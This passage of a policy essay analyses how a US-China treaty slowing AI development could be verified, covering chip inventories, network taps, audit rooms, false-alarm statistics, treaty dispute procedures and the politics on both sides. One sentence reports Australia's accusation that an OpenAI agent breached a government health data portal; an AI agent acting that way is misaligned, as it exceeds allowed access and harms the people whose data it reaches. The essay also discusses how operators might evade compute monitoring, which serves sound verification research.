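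*Article VII*, the part of a draft treaty that covers how chips are used, would require owners to switch off any hardware that inspectors can't yet verify, and inspectors would keep confirming that it was off. This is probably the most reliable check available today, but it is expensive. If chips last five years, switching off the example site for two years would waste 40% of its chips' useful life, worth $1.6 billion. That is at least 16 times the estimated cost of the verification equipment, a strong argument for developing and stockpiling the equipment before any agreement exists.

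### What the pilots can show

The existing pilots are tiny compared with such a rollout. Amodo's, for example, covers a single rack. Lucid Computing's test site should be more informative than a demonstration by the developer alone, because outsiders attack its safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a pilot in which the UK government's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests inside protected hardware. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence of how a hostile operator would behave.

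A small pilot also can't establish a low rate of false alarms. If one rack runs for 30 days without a false alarm, the same sampling arithmetic shows that the true rate could still be as high as one per rack every ten days, or 100 a day at the example site. Showing that the whole site would have no more than one a day takes 3,000 days of rack operation without a false alarm. That would take more than eight years with one rack, or a month with 100. The most useful next pilot would therefore cover about 100 racks that serve real customers, with an independent team trying to train on some of them in secret.

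### Practical gaps

Most of the tests so far used Nvidia chips. Huawei, Google and Graphcore have also built or announced some form of confidential computing, but inspectors would have to examine each design separately. For each design, they would also have to examine the programs that imitate the chip's rounding and the software that detects training from power readings. Countries could reduce the work by approving only a few chip types for large sites, though this would favor the companies that make those chips.

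In shared clouds, the owner of the chips and the user are different parties. Tom's Hardware reported that an Indonesian telecommunications company bought 32 racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips and that a Chinese startup rented the computing power. A sales record would list only the Indonesian buyer. The register would therefore need to list large customers as well as owners, and count the computing power a company rents toward its total. The case also shows why thresholds should be based on computing power instead of the number of chips. The racks contain 2,304 chips, fewer than 2,800, but a Blackwell chip is much faster than an H100, so the cluster would exceed the scenario's lower threshold.

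Military sites are a more serious gap. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examined thousands of procurement documents from China's military and concluded that it was acquiring advanced American chips. Other armed forces use AI chips too, and few would want to admit a rival's inspectors. If an agreement exempted military sites, their chips would have to count as undeclared. Exempting 1% of the world's computing power would exclude twice as much as the 0.5% that remains untraced in the Plan A scenario.

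The stock of chips also changes constantly. Tom's Hardware noted that datacenters would replace some of the millions of installed Hopper chips (the H100's generation) with newer ones, and that smugglers could buy the old ones, though it found no evidence that they had tried. If owners replaced a fifth of the scenario's 280 million H100-equivalents each year and lost track of 1% of the old ones, 560,000 would go missing annually. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Software changes even faster. The same paper cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies, about one a week, so inspectors would have to review and approve updates all year.

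### How ready each component is

In this table, "product" means that people already use the component for some purpose, but that purpose may be much easier than checking a hostile state. Several components would also have to work together, and no public test has combined them at the scale of a large datacenter.

| Component | Stage | Best evidence so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip inventory | Idea | Epoch's smuggling estimates and satellite studies of known sites | A blind count in one country, checked against a complete list |
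| Location checks | Laboratory test | Recognition of individual chips in small trials | An owner who moves chips and fakes the answers |
| Training detection from power and chip readings | Laboratory test | 98.2% accuracy on machines with up to eight chips | A busy site with thousands of chips, including reinforcement learning |
| Signed chip reports | Product | Commercial use, but physical attacks defeated some systems in 2025 | Current racks in a building that the attacker owns |
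| Network speed limits | Laboratory test | Amodo's prototype on network cards | Months of customer traffic, and the best training methods for slow links |
| Memory wipes | Laboratory test | An estimate of 43 minutes from tests on an H200 server | A complete 72-chip rack, including disks and switches |
| Frontend taps with recomputation | Pilot | Amodo's work on one rack | About 100 racks with real customers and secret violations |
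| Backend taps | Idea | Cost estimates and studies of optical losses | Reliable splitting at the speed of modern links |
| Size limits on each computation | Idea | An argument that large training runs can't fit | Outside experts trying to train within the limits |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Laboratory test | Proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters | A trillion-parameter model with the chips' own rounding |
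| Audit room with three independent systems | Idea | Redundant computers in aircraft and spacecraft | A working room that rival teams try to corrupt |
| Barriers against hidden signals | Idea | MIRI's three-week design study | A prototype under expert attack |
| Guards, cameras and seals | Product | Routine use, including in nuclear inspections | Attacks on the seals during normal datacenter repairs |
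| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Product | Long use in other fields | Whether staff would expose a secret state project |
| Inference-only chips | Product | Commercial chips sold for inference | Expert attempts to train large models on them |

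## Getting governments and companies to accept inspection

Network taps and audit rooms are useless until a government lets its rival install them. Governments have good reason to hesitate, because evidence that gives inspectors more assurance usually exposes more of the operator's secrets. A chip count reveals how much computing power a country has. A log of chip use also reveals when its laboratories run large experiments, and a search of the building may show what its armed forces are working on.

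Nuclear negotiators faced the same trade-off. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and strategy, describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to the article, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection.

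A hypothetical example shows why the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose instruments detected 70 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Inspecting seven of the tremors at random would give a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, while inspecting three would give a 37% chance. Negotiators can calculate these odds, but they still have to decide whether 37% is enough.

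### Why better checks can make agreement harder

The article considers a treaty under which the United States and China must declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Its central claim is that solving one problem in verifying such a treaty can make another worse. Closer access gives more assurance but reveals more secrets. Filters that protect those secrets leave some doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis finds more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use any remaining doubt to demand even closer access.

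The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. AI datacenters are somewhere in between, because they are easy to see but the same racks might serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

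Engineers have already run into this kind of conflict with hash groups, where more privacy means slower audits, and with encrypted racks, which can defeat network taps.

The article proposes a standard called filterability. Under this standard, the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, and the evidence of compliance should be separable from all other information. The article describes the chance of achieving this against a hostile state as "conjecture".

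Designs that hand over only commitments meet much of this standard. In Cankaya's design, the operator knows exactly what data left the building. If the operator adds secret random numbers to the data before hashing it, even a much better AI system in the future couldn't guess the contents. But the operator can't check what the inspecting party keeps, so it has to assume that party will store the hashes forever.

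The inspecting party could also learn about a site's customers and breakdowns from the number of hashes it sends. With one hash per 100 packets, the example site would send 1.44 million hashes a second at full load. The inspecting party would notice if that rate fell by a third every night, or to zero for two days in March. The operator could hide such changes by sending hashes at a constant rate and filling the gaps with hashes of empty records. If half the records were empty, inspectors would need twice as many checks for the same assurance about the real ones.

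That trade-off is real but small. The article's warning seems too pessimistic about the contents of the records, but more convincing about the other evidence that inspectors need. Chip inventories, power readings and searches for hidden cables all reveal facts that hashing can't hide. An intelligence agency could combine them with satellite images, hiring data and research publications to work out how quickly a rival could start a large project.

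### What Washington has said

The US administration has supported voluntary measures and rejected binding ones. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced an accord at the White House. The Standard (2026) reported that the companies had promised internal controls and independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Auditors could do this without learning whether a particular datacenter was training AI. Trump also repeated his support for building datacenters quickly. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

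The U.S. administration has become more willing to talk to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported in May that alarm over Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, had led both governments to discuss an emergency channel. But in the same article Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI.

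American voters are more cautious about AI than their government. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. These polls show some demand for a slowdown, but neither measured how many Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in US datacenters.

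### What Beijing has said

China calls for cooperation on AI safety but suspects that American proposals for limits are meant to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see such proposals as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. But later that year, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

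China's reaction to chip tracking shows how hard it would be to get American devices into Chinese datacenters. In July 2025, after US lawmakers had called for exported chips to report their location, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Tracking would have applied only to American exports, so a treaty with equal checks on both sides would remove part of the complaint. The fear of hidden access would remain, which is a strong reason to prefer designs in which each side relies on its own computers.

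In Shenzhen, President Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Chinese negotiators would find it hard to treat a request to count their chips as separate from an effort to cut off the supply.

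### A dialogue about incidents

The US and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a line of communication for AI incidents, according to the official September statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US statement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command. After the summit, he said the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

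None of these accounts mentions inspecting datacenters. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to notify each other of incidents but not to negotiate comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most US-China relations would allow.

The incident channel could still help the two governments prepare for verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need technical staff. A treaty on training would need all of these too.

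### Companies, customers and host countries

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and was vague about what pacing would involve, but still considered some preparation worthwhile. It also listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the industry figures who had suggested they would support managing the pace of development.

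Some companies have followed with limited steps. In December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators. The company had also published its base models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, as a possible way to track progress. Such figures can show outsiders how fast a company is advancing without revealing its methods. But OpenAI chooses what to publish, and it had already released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

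A company's interest in inspection depends largely on whether its rivals have to accept it too. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, but if its rivals also slow down, it mainly loses time. Verification could therefore help the more cautious companies, as long as the audits don't leak their algorithms to the less cautious ones.

Chip makers want to keep selling to both sides. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches, so it would probably resist hardware that can block workloads, but it may have less reason to oppose a tap on the cables outside its racks. Cloud customers such as hospitals and law firms would want to know whether an inspector's machine could load their prompts, and they might move to a provider outside the treaty if they couldn't get a clear answer.

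Countries that host datacenters for foreign companies already face pressure from Washington. Under the planned November rules, described in UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, datacenters would need a license if they could offer customers from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. That is about a quarter of the 2,800 H100-equivalents at which the Plan A scenario's lower threshold begins. Operators would have to check who owns and controls their customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would face extra licensing requirements.

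These countries might accept treaty inspectors in return for a reliable supply of chips. But China would be very unlikely to accept American license checks as neutral evidence, so host countries would need inspectors from both sides or from an organization both sides trust.

### What the treaty text has to settle

The first decision is who inspects. In the Plan A scenario, each side sends people to the other's sites. The War on the Rocks article argues instead for a jointly governed technical secretariat, which would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests Australia could provide verification. Australia has a direct interest, since it has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. But it is a US ally, so China would probably want a second country that it chose itself.

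Inspection may work best if a rival government and a secretariat that includes both sides each have their own right to ask for an audit. The rival has the strongest motive to search hard, but other governments would be more likely to believe the secretariat.

Military sites are harder, because no secretariat is likely to get free access to them. Negotiators could give each side a fixed allowance of uninspected chips. The break-even slowdown, beyond which stricter checks elsewhere add little, would be about 50-fold with an allowance of 2% and about 200-fold with 0.5%. Negotiators should therefore set the military allowance before the standard for civilian sites. Inspectors would also need to confirm that each side stayed within its allowance, perhaps by counting the exempt chips as they entered and left.

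The rules on customer data should specify which machines may load a conversation, how long the operator must keep it and what an audit may release. IFP describes another option, in which a trusted AI system inspects sensitive files, gives the shortest possible answer and then has its memory wiped. This would keep people from reading customers' conversations, but both governments would have to trust the AI system's judgment and the machine that ran it. Verifying a ban on training may not require showing customers' text to anyone outside the company if traffic and the size of each computation are limited.

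Who pays affects how inspectors behave. If the operator bears all the cost of interruptions, the inspecting party has no reason to keep them short. If the inspecting party pays, it may inspect too little. One solution is for the operator to pay for the equipment and for a fixed number of hours of disruption a year, and for the inspecting party to compensate it for any disruption beyond that. The two sides would then bargain over the number of hours, as negotiators did over the number of inspections in 1963.

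### A hash that doesn't match

The treaty must also specify in advance what happens when a check fails. Suppose the audit room at the example site performs 3,000 audits a day and ordinary storage errors corrupt one record in 100,000. Even an honest operator would have a mismatch about once a month.

One Tuesday, the room reports that the plaintext behind a hash doesn't match. The operator had compared this hash with its own copy of the traffic when the tap produced it, and raised no objection, so it can't easily blame the tap now. Either something changed the record later or the audit room made a mistake. The two sides could investigate in steps, each of which reveals a little more:

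| Deadline | What happens | What the operator has to disclose | Finding that closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | The operator preserves every copy, and all three audit systems hash the record again | Nothing new | The record matches, so an audit machine was faulty |
| Day 1 | The operator supplies a backup | Which disk held the record, and its error log | The backup matches, so the disk was faulty |
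| Day 3 | The room checks 300 random records from the same rack and the same week | The type of work the rack was doing | All 300 match, so the loss counts toward an agreed allowance |
| Day 5 | Inspectors switch off the rack and examine its seals, camera recordings and power readings | Physical access to one rack | The evidence points to a fault |
| Day 10 | A joint commission classifies the case as a fault, unexplained or a suspected breach | A summary that both sides have agreed to release | The commission finds a fault |

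If all 300 records match, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the rack's records for that week are false. If several don't match, a single broken disk sector is unlikely to be the cause, and inspectors next examine the rack itself. The deadlines are short because nobody knows at the start whether the problem affects one rack or hundreds, and the whole site could complete a large training run in 16 days.

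An operator that has lost both copies can't prove its innocence. The allowance for unexplained losses should be too small to hide a training run in, and frequent use of it should trigger a visit.

The number of mismatches needed to trigger a site visit also matters. If two in one day led directly to a visit, an honest site would be visited needlessly about once every six years. The Plan A scenario's total computing power would fill about 3,900 such sites, which together would have nearly two needless visits a day. Requiring three mismatches would reduce this to one every two months worldwide. An operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records would still have a 58% chance of triggering a visit on any given day, and a 97% chance within four days.

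If the commission needed a unanimous vote, the accused government could block every finding. Each side should be able to publish its own conclusion without revealing trade secrets. The consequences could start with the loss of the rack and then of the site's license. In a serious case, the other side could be allowed to suspend its own obligations for the same amount of computing power. If the parties had not agreed on these steps, a government that found a violation might have to choose between doing nothing and abandoning the treaty.

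### Objections to inspection

Civil liberties groups could object that verification creates an enormous surveillance system. Operators would have to store users' conversations. The inspecting party would get only hashes of them, but an operator's own government might demand the text. Whoever controls the list of approved models would also have considerable power over which AI systems people could use.

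These are good arguments against rules that judge how each customer uses a model. They are weaker against a ban on training, because inspectors can enforce much of the ban with bandwidth caps and can have records deleted after weeks instead of years. Power can also become concentrated without an agreement. IFP warns that a company with automated AI research might use much more capable models internally than anyone else could buy.

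The more serious objection for the leading country may be that it has the most to lose. If a temporary lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would gain little from warning its rival or accepting limits. The War on the Rocks article concedes that its proposal doesn't work in that situation, because "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The case for inspection is stronger if neither side can be sure of staying ahead. This fits fairly well with McGuire's view that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Inspection would also give the leader reliable information about its rival, which is worth more when the gap is small.

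Others worry that inspections could create false confidence, because a site might pass every check while researchers elsewhere found ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, adds that the field shouldn't put most of its technical and political effort into one kind of agreement. Verifying that permitted training stays within limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

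Her point matters politically because most of the industry leaders who want pacing have asked to slow development, not stop it, and an inference-only rule at every large site would stop it. The techniques closest to working therefore suit an agreement that governments currently seem unlikely to sign. Governments could reduce this mismatch by applying the inference-only rule to some sites and allowing declared training at a few others, where inspectors could concentrate the more difficult checks.

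Engineers have a reason to develop verification tools before governments want a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting datacenters down, which a government in a crisis might reject because of the cost. IFP similarly fears that, without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

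The history of test bans also supports starting research early. The US government started Project Vela, its program for detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, four years before the first test ban treaty. That treaty banned the kinds of test that could be detected without intrusive inspection. The limits of detection helped determine what the signatories could ban, although research had not created the will to sign.

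### Work that can start without a treaty

IFP offers the most detailed plan for the US government. It says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would buy or borrow AI hardware for testing, since a rack can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. It would also offer prizes for solving specific problems, such as recognizing training from power readings.

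One proposal is a contest between teams that each have a small cluster. The teams would sign mock agreements, build verification systems and run real AI workloads. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving another team had broken one. The consortium would then coordinate a pilot datacenter, where intelligence agencies would try to evade verification.

Each contest cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough for about ten racks at the power use assumed for the example site. Testing one cluster could reveal weaknesses quickly, but it would take 300 days to reach the 3,000 rack-days needed to establish a low false-alarm rate. Five clusters running the same system could reach that total in two months.

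MIRI's researchers start from the equipment. Cankaya's inference-only retrofit addresses a smaller problem and could produce a usable system sooner, but it offers little to governments that want to permit limited training. Harack's report, from the Oxford Martin School, covers a broader range of possible agreements. Its approach is the easiest of the three to adapt if negotiators choose an unexpected rule, but it offers less guidance on what a team should build in the near term.

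The three plans are largely compatible. A consortium could pay for Cankaya's retrofit as its first pilot and use the results to decide which of the broader research questions to fund. The main conflict is within the institute's plan, which recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, but also tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies. Each of these may make sense for the United States, and intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden datacenters in any case. But if an American verification system arrived along with new chip controls, Chinese officials who already expect a trap would see it as part of one.

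The consortium could reduce this suspicion by publishing its designs and inviting foreign teams to attack them. Chinese engineers could then build their own version from Chinese parts and test whether it gave the same results. IFP suggests that national AI institutes could enter the contest and that countries with such institutes should cooperate on verification. Neither government would have to promise a slowdown, and a joint test on a few racks containing no secrets would expose very little.
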